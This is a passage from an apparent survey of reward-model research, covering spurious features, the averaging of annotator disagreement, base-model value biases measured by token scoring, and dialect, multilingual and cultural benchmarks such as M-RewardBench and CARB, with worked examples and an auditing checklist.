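Collecting more data of the same kind may not remove a stand-in feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear model much like the two-feature example, trained with DPO. People's preferences in the model depend only on "core" features, but a "spurious" feature can gain weight either because it is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones or because it varies together with a core feature, as American phrasing does with clarity. Both are properties of the process that generates the pairs, so the problem persists even with unlimited data from that process.

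Kobalczyk and van der Schaar agree that perfectly correlated features cannot be separated, but they hold that a large amount of data can overcome a strong, imperfect correlation. In the example, the data would need some pairs that compare a clear local answer with an unclear American one, because the three rows of the table give different predictions for those pairs. Even a few such pairs would help, but if a model measures clarity poorly, phrasing may still help it predict the winner.

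Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied which shortcuts reward models learn in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, using two of the datasets described above, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama reward model on each of 25 random subsets. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets. If the 20 models trained on a comparison predict the person's choice much better than the other five do, they have memorised the choice instead of learning a rule that covers it. The researchers then looked for properties of the answers and annotators that were associated with good or bad predictions.

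In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which of the 21 language models had written each answer. The reward model was not given the models' names, so it must have recognised their styles. It learned to favour the styles of models that people generally liked, and did badly on unseen pairs where a popular model lost to an unpopular one. This is the same error as the American-phrasing one, except that the style is a model's rather than a country's.

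Community Alignment has a single source of answers, so the reward model could not use this shortcut. Here it was much worse at predicting the unseen choices of annotators with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment meant to bring in less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or topics, and they conclude that the model memorised an artefact of recruitment. But these annotators may also have had tastes that nobody else's comparisons could predict, in which case the second wave filled a real gap in coverage.

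The reward models also relied too heavily on length and compliance. They generally favoured longer, more complex or more compliant answers. They memorised exceptions in the training data, such as a refusal that someone preferred, but still followed the general pattern on new pairs. A community that values brevity, or would rather a chatbot declined certain requests, would therefore start at a disadvantage if its comparisons were missing from the data.

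These associations do not establish causes. The estimates for unseen pairs are also noisy because each pair was held out only five times. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

### When extrapolation works

Reward models often generalise to people who supplied none of their training data. OpenAI tested this for InstructGPT by dividing its annotators into five groups, training reward models on data from four and testing them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose data they had trained on. The gap is small, given that two annotators agreed only about 73% of the time. But this was a fairly easy test, because all the annotators had passed the same screening and judged the same mostly English prompts under the same instructions.

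How well a reward model generalises to new wording depends on its type. Razin and colleagues compared the standard design, which they call explicit, with the implicit reward model that DPO creates. An implicit reward model scores an answer as β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which is the log of how many times likelier training has made the answer, multiplied by a constant β.

In a simple test, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases of the answers. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit models got only about 2% right. An explicit score depends on the representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit score depends on the probabilities of particular words, and making one phrase more likely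 can make its paraphrase less likely.

The team then trained both types on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat comparisons, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy was:

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of chat data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat answers paraphrased, or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

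Explicit models handled new wording better, but implicit ones did better on mathematics and code, and Razin's team does not explain why. When trained only on mathematics, both types ranked chat and code answers with about chance accuracy, so good representations are not enough if the training comparisons have little to do with the new task.

The most encouraging evidence comes from reward models that score text in a language where they were trained on no comparisons. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgements of summaries in six languages and of dialogue in three, then used these reward models to improve models writing in a different language. In the best cases, people preferred the improved model's output to the original's more than 70% of the time.

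A reward model trained in a different language from the policy's sometimes worked better than one trained in the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model can come to rely on particular words in its training language, and that a policy writing in another language rarely uses those words. Their evidence is weak, because word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when the languages matched and 63% when they did not.

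In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained reward models on the English originals and on each translation, starting from two multilingual models with 3 billion parameters each. On a translated benchmark, the English-trained reward models beat those trained in the language of the test by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average. Errors in the machine translation may explain some of this gap. Hong and colleagues suggest that training in English also helped because it disturbed the base model's representations least, preserving what the model had already learned about other languages.

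Despite these averages, the English-trained reward models were 14.0 and 11.1 points worse than the Chinese-trained ones on ordinary chat in Chinese. They made up for it mainly on reasoning questions, where they were 26.7 and 16.9 points better. The quality of a conversational reply may depend on whether the conversation is in English or Chinese, which doesn't affect whether a program is correct.

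Translated benchmarks are a poor test of local preferences because both answers are translations, and the better one is usually better for reasons that still hold after translation. In the two-feature example, they measure whether clarity carries over and barely measure local fit. Wu's team also warns that people may judge culture-specific tasks differently across languages. The same limit applies to *CroCo* (2026), in which two recent models beat earlier ones on a benchmark translated into 23 languages. *mR3* (2025) reports that language models used as judges have been less reliable outside English, although training one on 72 languages also improved its reasoning in languages absent from that training.

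*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests more directly whether reward models can adapt to different preferences. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, along with prompts that each called for one of them. One prompt is a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is a request for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer from a pair 70.0% of the time and from all four 49.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. The prompts were in English and described what the user wanted, which is help a reward model doesn't get when a preference is unstated because everyone in a community takes it for granted.

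### Disagreement that the loss averages away

Sometimes the right people have compared the right answers, and the loss still discards what they disagree about. If 70% of annotators prefer answer a to answer b, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by

log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The difference doesn't depend on who the other 30% are. If they belong to a religious minority who always prefer b, it gives the wrong order for all of them.

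Recruiting a different mix of annotators changes the score difference but doesn't solve the problem. If the minority supplies only 10% of the annotators, the difference grows to log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2. If the developer recruits none of them, the annotators are unanimous, and the loss keeps pushing the scores apart until training stops. If the minority supplies 60%, the order of the scores reverses and is wrong for everyone else. New comparisons can supply a missing contrast, but more comparisons from the same mix of people only measure the same average more precisely.

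Averaging can even overturn a majority when there are three or more answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite earlier work showing that it amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their total wins against all the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers a, b, c, and 40% rank them b, c, a. Answer a wins 60% of the time against each rival, totaling 1.2. Answer b wins 40% of the time against a and always beats c, totaling 1.4. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks b first, although 60% of people prefer a to b. If c were not an option, the fit would rank a first.

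Disagreement between annotators can also be hard to detect when different people ask different questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and prefer more technical answers. If annotators write their own prompts, the reward model learns the experts' preference for technical answers to specialised questions. It may then favour jargon when a worried patient asks such a question.

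Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied how much agreement among Malaysians is hidden when only one answer can win. When asked when the country became independent, some Malaysians would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did. Others would say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers drew topics from Malaysian websites and had three language models answer each of 107 prompts. Three of the study's 20 participants judged each set of answers and could accept any number of them. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted the same two or more answers, so picking a single winner would have discarded an answer with majority support.

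Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, which is close to the actual 79%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that different points of view were involved. For instance, all three accepted a pragmatic business answer about the use of Malay in a private company. Two also accepted an answer about the tension between the national language and office norms, because it explained both sides.

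Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. Picking a single winner is harsher than training with the Bradley-Terry loss, which would give two almost equally popular answers almost equal scores. Most of the loss of variety would come later, if a policy learned to give only the higher-scoring answer. But their concern about forced choices applies to ordinary preference data too, because an annotator who considers both 1957 and 1963 correct still has to mark one as worse.

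## Testing a reward model for values taken from its base model

Researchers can test what a reward model takes from its base model by training two reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, but starting from different base models. If their scores differ by more than chance would explain, the base models are the likely cause. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama and with Gemma, Google's family of open models. Before running the experiment, they looked for the same difference in reward models that other developers had published.

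### Scoring every one-word answer

The test builds on a method that Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, call exhaustive token search. It has four steps:

1. Choose a question that invites a short answer and involves a value judgement, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Give the reward model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, as the answer, and record each score. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.
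3. Sort the tokens by score and keep only the ranks. Raw scores are not comparable, since one reward model's average was about −30 and another's about 17.
4. Look up where the words from an expert-made list of value words fall in the ranking.

The method needs no sampling, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a policy gives. But it only works for very short answers, because Llama's vocabulary already allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

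In the 2025 paper, two reward models from one developer gave different rankings, although the developer had trained them on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love". It also gave a high score to "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues took this as a sign that training for harmlessness had shaped one model and training for helpfulness the other. If the preference data were the same, however, the difference more likely came from the base models.

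### Agency and communion

The 2026 paper used word lists instead of such impressions. Psychologists use "agency" for concerns about achieving one's own goals, as in "freedom", "success" and "ability", and "communion" for concerns about relationships with others, as in "love", "family" and "friendship". For example, they have used this distinction to show that recommendation letters describe female candidates as more communal and less agentic than male ones.

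The published dictionary for these two concepts includes word stems, such as "achiev*". Christian's team completed the stems by hand, because an automatic search would have turned "win*" into "winter". This gave 963 words, 162 of them nouns. The team used a second dictionary for five moral concepts: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

The researchers then tested ten reward models from near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark and public leaderboard that measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. To save computing time, they scored only the nouns on the lists instead of the whole vocabulary. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The prompts varied the adjective, the scope ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and the request for a single word.

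For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for questions about the worst thing. The reversal matters because a reward model might score a word highly whatever the question. A model that ranks "success" high as the best thing and low as the worst is responding to the word's meaning.

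The difference had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen result from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Christian's team calls this a medium effect, although by the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

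The Llama-based models favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

Results for the five moral concepts were less clear. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which looks more like a tendency to rank certain words higher for either question than like a value.

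A survey of published models cannot isolate the base model's effect, because the models also differ in size and RewardBench rank. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion, and those three also outranked every Llama-based model on RewardBench. In the 2025 data, the base model considered alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens. When Christian and colleagues also took RewardBench rank into account, the base model's contribution became small and was not statistically significant. The 54 prompts don't solve this problem, since they are all variants of the same two questions.

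### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the difference comes from the base models, it should also appear in models that were never trained as reward models. Christian and colleagues measured how likely the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) were to answer the prompts with each of 82 nouns. Llama again ranked agency words higher for the best thing and Gemma ranked communion words higher, with the reverse for the worst thing. The pattern also held for the pretrained versions, so it existed before any instruction tuning or preference training of these models.

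To find the largest differences without a word list, the team treated the gap between two language models as a reward. The starting point is the KL-penalised objective used in reinforcement learning. The policy π that maximises it exactly is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

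r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

This is the implicit reward used in DPO, with an extra term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The algebra works for any two language models that give every answer some probability, even if neither was trained from the other. For models 1 and 2, the implicit reward is

r₁→₂(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

The implicit reward is the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 if a developer trained model 1 on it to the exact optimum. Since c(x) is the same for all answers and β only rescales the reward, the logarithm of the ratio is enough to rank tokens.

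In practice the plain ratio gives odd results. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a hundred million, the ratio is 10,000, though neither model would ever produce the token. Christian's team therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. With p for a token's probability under model 1 and q for its probability under model 2, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

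½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" with probability 0.10 and Llama with probability 0.50. The average is 0.30 and the logarithm of 0.50 / 0.10 is 1.61, so the score is 0.30 × 1.61 ≈ 0.48. The table adds two more invented cases:

| Token | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | log q − log p | Average of p and q | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
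| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | 0.40 | −0.44 |
| Nonsense token | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.000000005 | 0.00000005 |

The plain logarithm would rank the nonsense token far above "Freedom", but the weighting keeps it from ranking high. Swapping the two models only reverses the sign of every score, so it doesn't matter which model comes first.

The researchers checked the measure on a difference they had created. They fine-tuned Gemma to answer the positive questions with ten words such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", then compared it with the original on held-out questions. All ten words ranked in the top ten by weighted score. This is a fairly easy test, because the fine-tuned model answered every held-out question with one of these words.

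The real comparison used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and covered the 85,517 tokens that the two models shared. "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.504, meaning it was the token that most distinguished Llama from Gemma. "Love" came second from the bottom at −0.386, just above a formatting symbol. Many other high-ranking tokens were fragments such as "Un" and "Cur", which could begin several words.

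The team repeated this for 21 combinations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every combination, and the gap generally grew with model size. The larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have stronger values. With the same Llama model, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 against the smallest Gemma to 1.29 against the largest, so the largest Gemma must give "Freedom" a lower probability than the smallest does. It might do so just because it gives more probability to its most likely answer.

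### How much preference data reduces the gap

For the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 3-billion-parameter Llama. They trained each Gemma and Llama pair on the same data with the same settings, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The training data were Skywork v0.2, which had about 77,000 comparisons, and subsets of Unified Feedback with about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and used it to score every token in its vocabulary.

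In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved copy and narrowed over the first four. The ranks of agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. Training raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers". It raised the Llama-based model's scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy". So the preference data contained information about these values, and it moved the two models towards each other.

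Each training step used 16 comparisons, so the ranks settled after roughly 51,000 comparisons. The run went through the dataset twice. The comparisons in the last third of the first pass were still new to the model, but they did little to narrow the gap.

Across the separate runs, larger datasets left smaller gaps, and the source of the comparisons made little difference. About 100,000 comparisons appeared necessary to reduce the difference between Gemma and Llama. That figure is only a rough guide because it rests on a single dataset size above 77,000, one question and apparently one training run per condition. Eisenstein's team found that the random seed alone can change which answers a reward model prefers.

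The number also depends on the base models. In an exploratory run, the team added a reward model built on Qwen2.5, a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This reward model leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown. After 106,000 comparisons, the Qwen-based model still differed from both others.

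The training method may matter as well. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, designed a reward model that keeps more of its base model. Yang's team kept the next-token layer alongside the new scoring layer and trained both:

total loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss

The second term keeps the shared layers useful for writing text, and α sets its weight. In one version, the model learns to write the preferred answers while it learns to score them. With 400,000 training comparisons, this raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8% on one unfamiliar test and from 72.1% to 73.2% on data like its training data. With only 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on the unfamiliar test rose from 70.3% to 78.7%.

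Christian and colleagues tested finished reward models of this type and found a striking gap between the Gemma and Llama versions after more than 630,000 comparisons. They suspect that preserving the base model's abilities also preserves its biases, but they did not test this by training the same models with and without the extra term. If they are right, a developer who uses this design to make up for limited data would also keep more of the base model's biases. The "love" and "freedom" models from the 2025 paper have this design too, so the contrast between them may be larger than it would be for a standard pair of reward models.

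The team's training method may also have preserved some of the gap. The team used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. This saves memory but limits how much training can change the model. Training all the weights might close the gap with fewer comparisons.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on far more data, in a mixture that includes 26 million curated pairs. Christian's team did not test these models, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured other biases in three of them. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama sided with the user 31% of the time. The Qwen-based model of the same size, trained with the same pipeline, did so 24% of the time. Differences between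 base models can apparently survive training on a very large dataset, though these tests did not measure agency or communion. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, also report that the base model has a lasting influence on how policies weigh honesty against kindness.

### Inheritance, coverage and real answers

The controlled runs are good evidence of inheritance because the reward models were trained on the same comparisons with the same settings, yet they differed in the same direction as their base models. The difference was also largest early in training. The main objection to the survey doesn't apply to these runs, because the two base models were of similar size.

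These experiments are much weaker evidence about coverage. Christian's team varied the source and number of comparisons, but not which topics or groups of people the data included. The remaining gap would be expected if few comparisons set an agency-minded answer against a communal one, since the loss would then have little effect on that contrast, but the researchers did not count such comparisons. A direct test would be to train reward models from two base models, once on a full dataset and once with all comparisons about, say, family life removed, and check whether the removal widens the gap more on questions about families than on other questions.

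Comparing base models also cannot reveal a leaning that they share. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues compared reward models with the choices of 12,515 volunteers on EloEverything, a website where people pick the better of two things from Wikipedia. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.55 between two reward models but only 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers. The volunteers put "Black people" at about 203rd of some 7,500 items, while the reward models' average rank was 6,591st, a problem that comparing Gemma with Llama would have missed. The researchers suspect that such groups often appear in the rejected, unsafe answers in preference data. The volunteers were not a representative sample.

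The test is also limited by its use of one-word answers, because people seldom ask a chatbot for the greatest thing in the world. A reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" may still score a warm reply above a colder one when a user has quarrelled with a sister. For longer answers, the 2025 paper used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. The results resembled those for single tokens, but the researchers did not formally test for differences in values. Agency and communion are only two of many dimensions on which base models could differ, and they don't correspond neatly to any culture or religion.

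Christian and colleagues say that the bias shows up in the behaviour of language models trained on these scores, but their evidence is the list of highest-scoring tokens. They did not train a language model with any of the reward models. Ranks are also little guide to what training would do, because reinforcement learning depends on the size of score differences, and two tokens ranked thousands of places apart can have almost the same score.

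### A checklist for choosing a base model

An auditor who helps a developer choose a base model could take these steps:

1. Use accuracy to draw up a shortlist, and test values separately. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 base models and found gains of 3% to 14% over Llama models of similar size. They measured performance, not values. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a reward model's benchmark rank does not predict its gender or occupational bias, and an overall bias score can hide biases that cancel out.
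2. Before training anything, compare the candidates with the mixture-weighted log-ratio, which requires only their token probabilities. Write questions for the setting where people will use the model, and ask each in a positive and a negative form.
3. Test the exact version that the developer will start from. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that abilities gained in instruction tuning appear to carry over to the reward model, and a bias can even reverse between training stages, as some dialect scores do.
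4. Train small reward models from at least two model families on the developer's own data, with several random seeds each. Save copies during training to see whether the gap is still narrowing, and do not assume that 100,000 comparisons will be enough.
5. Ask people from the intended community to rank the same answers. Their rankings can reveal a bias that all the candidates share.
6. Repeat the test with full-length answers that are equally good but differ in the value of interest, and record score differences as well as ranks.
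7. Consider the policy at the same time. When Malik and colleagues trained one policy against 17 reward models, results dropped significantly if the reward model had started from a different model than the policy. A reward model from the same family may therefore work better, but it is also more likely to share the policy's biases and to reward a familiar style. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested were weakly sensitive to the writing styles of particular language models.

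## Testing a reward model on cultures, languages and dialects

A reward model can rank near the top of an English benchmark and still fail for a particular group of users. Researchers look for such failures in three main ways. The first is to rewrite a text in another dialect or language while keeping its meaning, so that any change in score must come from the wording. The second is to write questions whose right answer depends on the culture and count how often the reward model scores that answer highest. The third is to have the reward model score answers to survey questions and compare the scores with people's opinions.

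### The same text in another dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They removed the programming questions from RewardBench and used a rule-based program to convert the remaining 1,843 prompts and their answers into African American Language. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" They assumed that the better answer to each prompt was still better after conversion.

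All 17 models picked the better answer less often in African American Language than in the original mainstream English. The drop averaged about 4 points, reached 7 at most, and was statistically significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the question was in mainstream English, but scored "1234" higher in the converted version. The researchers also found little African American Language in the preference datasets used to train such models, which they consider a plausible but partial explanation for the drop.

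Since the request is the same in both versions, the drop can't come from dialect speakers asking about different topics, but it could come from clumsy conversion. In an earlier check of the program's pronunciation rules, students who spoke the dialect rated converted texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

Mire and colleagues compared the scores of matching answers in mainstream English and in text converted to African American Language. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03. The researchers then tested 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, in which people had written both versions. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. Tweets without a prompt are unlike chatbot answers, so the second test has limits too. Still,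 the different results suggest that part of the large effect on converted text may be a penalty for awkward wording of any kind. An auditor could check this by adding random typing errors to the mainstream text and measuring how far the scores fall.

When the prompt was in dialect, all 17 models also scored replies in mainstream English above replies in the dialect. Whether this is a fault depends on what speakers of the dialect want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one using standard American English. The drop in accuracy is easier to interpret, because a reply that reveals someone's PIN is bad in any dialect.

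### A dialect signal that changes direction

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) looked for dialect gaps at several stages of training, using 1,200 reasoning problems in both standard American English and African American Language. All nine pretrained models already predicted the dialect text less accurately, by an average of 0.56 nats per token, so they typically gave each token a probability about 1.75 times lower. Instruction-tuned models also answered about 3% fewer of the dialect problems correctly.

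To test ten finished reward models, Elle paired each problem with its correct answer and calculated

gap = r(standard problem, answer) − r(dialect problem, answer)

If a reward model responded only to meaning, its average gap would be zero. For eight of the ten models it was significantly different from zero, but the direction depended on the task:

| Task | Average gap | Version with the higher score |
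|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | Standard |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | No significant difference |
| Logic | −0.08 | Dialect |
| Planning | −0.14 | Dialect |

The effects were small, with a Cohen's d of at most 0.25, and every model changed direction between tasks.

Elle concludes that such unstable scores cannot correct the gap left by pretraining. To close that gap, the rewards would have to push the policy towards answering equally well in both dialects on every kind of problem. Rewards that are higher for the standard version on algorithms and for the dialect version on planning push in opposite directions and partly cancel out. The score differences also give the policy no information about which answers are correct, because both scores being compared are for the same correct answer. A reward model that helped would score correct answers clearly above wrong ones when the question is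 in the dialect, which is closer to what the accuracy test in *Rejected Dialects* measures.

The gap may also matter less for reinforcement learning than it seems. The two versions of a problem are different prompts, and the zero point of the scores can differ between prompts, so a reward model could have a large gap and still rank the answers to every prompt correctly. GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt, so a gap that is the same for every answer would cancel out. But the gap would matter if a developer used raw scores to filter training data, because a fixed threshold would remove more text in one dialect than in the other.

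Two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) suggest that reward models don't simply inherit their biases from pretraining. The one built on the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama scored the standard version 0.41 higher on average, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama scored the dialect version 0.19 higher. If both had kept what Llama learned from its pretraining text, they should favor the same version. Christian's team found no such reversal for agency and communion.

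The reversal could still be inherited from whichever version of the base model the developer started from, since instruction tuning may have changed the leaning before preference training began. It could also be due to chance. Elle did not train any models, so there is only one reward model of each kind, and another random seed might give a different result.

Elle also used the one-word test from Christian's team and got nearly the opposite result. Tokens that occurred only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever than tokens that occurred only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Scores for single words are therefore a poor guide to scores for whole texts. The two lists also differ in more than dialect, since "Calculate" belongs in a maths problem and would be an odd answer in any dialect.

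### The same questions in 23 languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) applied the matched-text method to languages in *M-RewardBench*. They translated about 2,900 RewardBench items into 23 languages with Google Translate, and removed items that only work in English, such as requests for rhymes.

Every reward model tested did worse in these languages than in English. Language models prompted to act as judges lost about 3 points on average, while conventional reward models and the implicit ones created by DPO lost more than 8. Averaged over the models, accuracy was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%). Among the ten best models, two lost more than 20 points on ordinary chat, but the average loss on reasoning was 2.3 points.

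Translation errors explain part of the loss. Scores were 1 to 3 points higher with Google Translate than with a weaker translation program. An auditor who finds a gap in one language should therefore have native speakers read some of the items before blaming the reward model.

Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the translated answers. The speakers initially agreed with the benchmark's labels on 80% to 87% of items. Most disagreements were about safety prompts, where an annotator had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The team treated these as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and revised the labels, which raised agreement to 94% to 98%. This is a sensible way to check translations, but it means the benchmark cannot show whether people in Indonesia and the United States want different answers.

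### How an average can hide a failure

*Rejected Dialects* and *M-RewardBench* both tested Tülu 2.5 13B, another Ai2 reward model. In *Rejected Dialects*, it picked the better answer on 80% of the mainstream English items. In *M-RewardBench*, it averaged 66.9% across the 23 languages, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 75.2% in Portuguese but only 56.3% in Hindi, and below 58% in Greek, Hebrew and Persian.

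Suppose a developer tests this model on a sample of its users' prompts, 90% of them in English and 10% in Hindi. The English and Hindi figures come from slightly different sets of items, but if they hold for this sample, the overall accuracy is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 56.3% ≈ 77.6%

This looks respectable, but the model is close to guessing in Hindi. To see how close, suppose it recognises the better answer in a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Half of its guesses are right, so

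accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2, which gives k = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this measure, the model recognises the better answer in 60% of the English pairs and about 13% of the Hindi ones.

Using the average to choose between versions can make the problem worse. A new version that scored 81% in English and 50% in Hindi would average 77.9%. The developer would see a small improvement, although the new version would do no better than chance in Hindi.

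Reporting each group's accuracy beside the average would reveal this, as long as each group has enough test items. With 100 Hindi pairs, the 95% margin of error around 56.3% is about 10 points, so the auditor could not distinguish the model's performance from random guessing. With 2,870 pairs, about the number that *M-RewardBench* has per language, the margin is about 2 points. It also makes sense to split each language's score by type of task, because accuracy drops more on chat than on reasoning.

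### Questions whose answer depends on the culture

Translated benchmarks barely measure local preferences, so *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark built from questions about particular cultures. It has 8,576 prompts for ten cultures, each represented by one language. The prompts cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language, including the meaning of idioms. The questions about values come from the World Values Survey.

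Each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, all written by language models. To get the right answers, the researchers gave strong models reference material about the culture in question. To get the wrong ones, they deliberately gave models references that did not match. A reward model has to score the right answer highest, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows the best judge, the best conventional reward model, and another conventional model from the top ten:

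| Language of the culture | Qwen3-235B (judge) | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83.4% | 78.1% | 75.3% |
| Chinese | 81.4% | 74.9% | 71.9% |
| Thai | 79.8% | 73.6% | 68.6% |
| Vietnamese | 78.4% | 69.9% | 64.3% |
| Japanese | 78.1% | 76.6% | 73.6% |
| Russian | 78.0% | 71.5% | 69.9% |
| Korean | 76.4% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Spanish | 72.0% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
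| English | 71.5% | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Arabic | 69.9% | 67.6% | 66.9% |
| Average | 76.5% | 73.0% | 71.0% |

The questions differ by culture, so a higher score for German than for Arabic may just mean that the German questions were easier. Comparing models on the same culture is safer. The Llama-based reward model beats the Qwen judge by 6 points in English but trails it by 14 in Vietnamese, so a developer who chose between them based on English results would pick the worse one for users in Vietnam.

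All the leading models did well on safety. Values were the hardest domain, and results varied most between cultures there. The values results are also the hardest to interpret, because CARB treats one answer as right for a whole culture. The five-country survey behind Community Alignment found that people's values varied mostly within countries, so a reward model marked wrong on a values question may have chosen an answer that many people in that culture would prefer.

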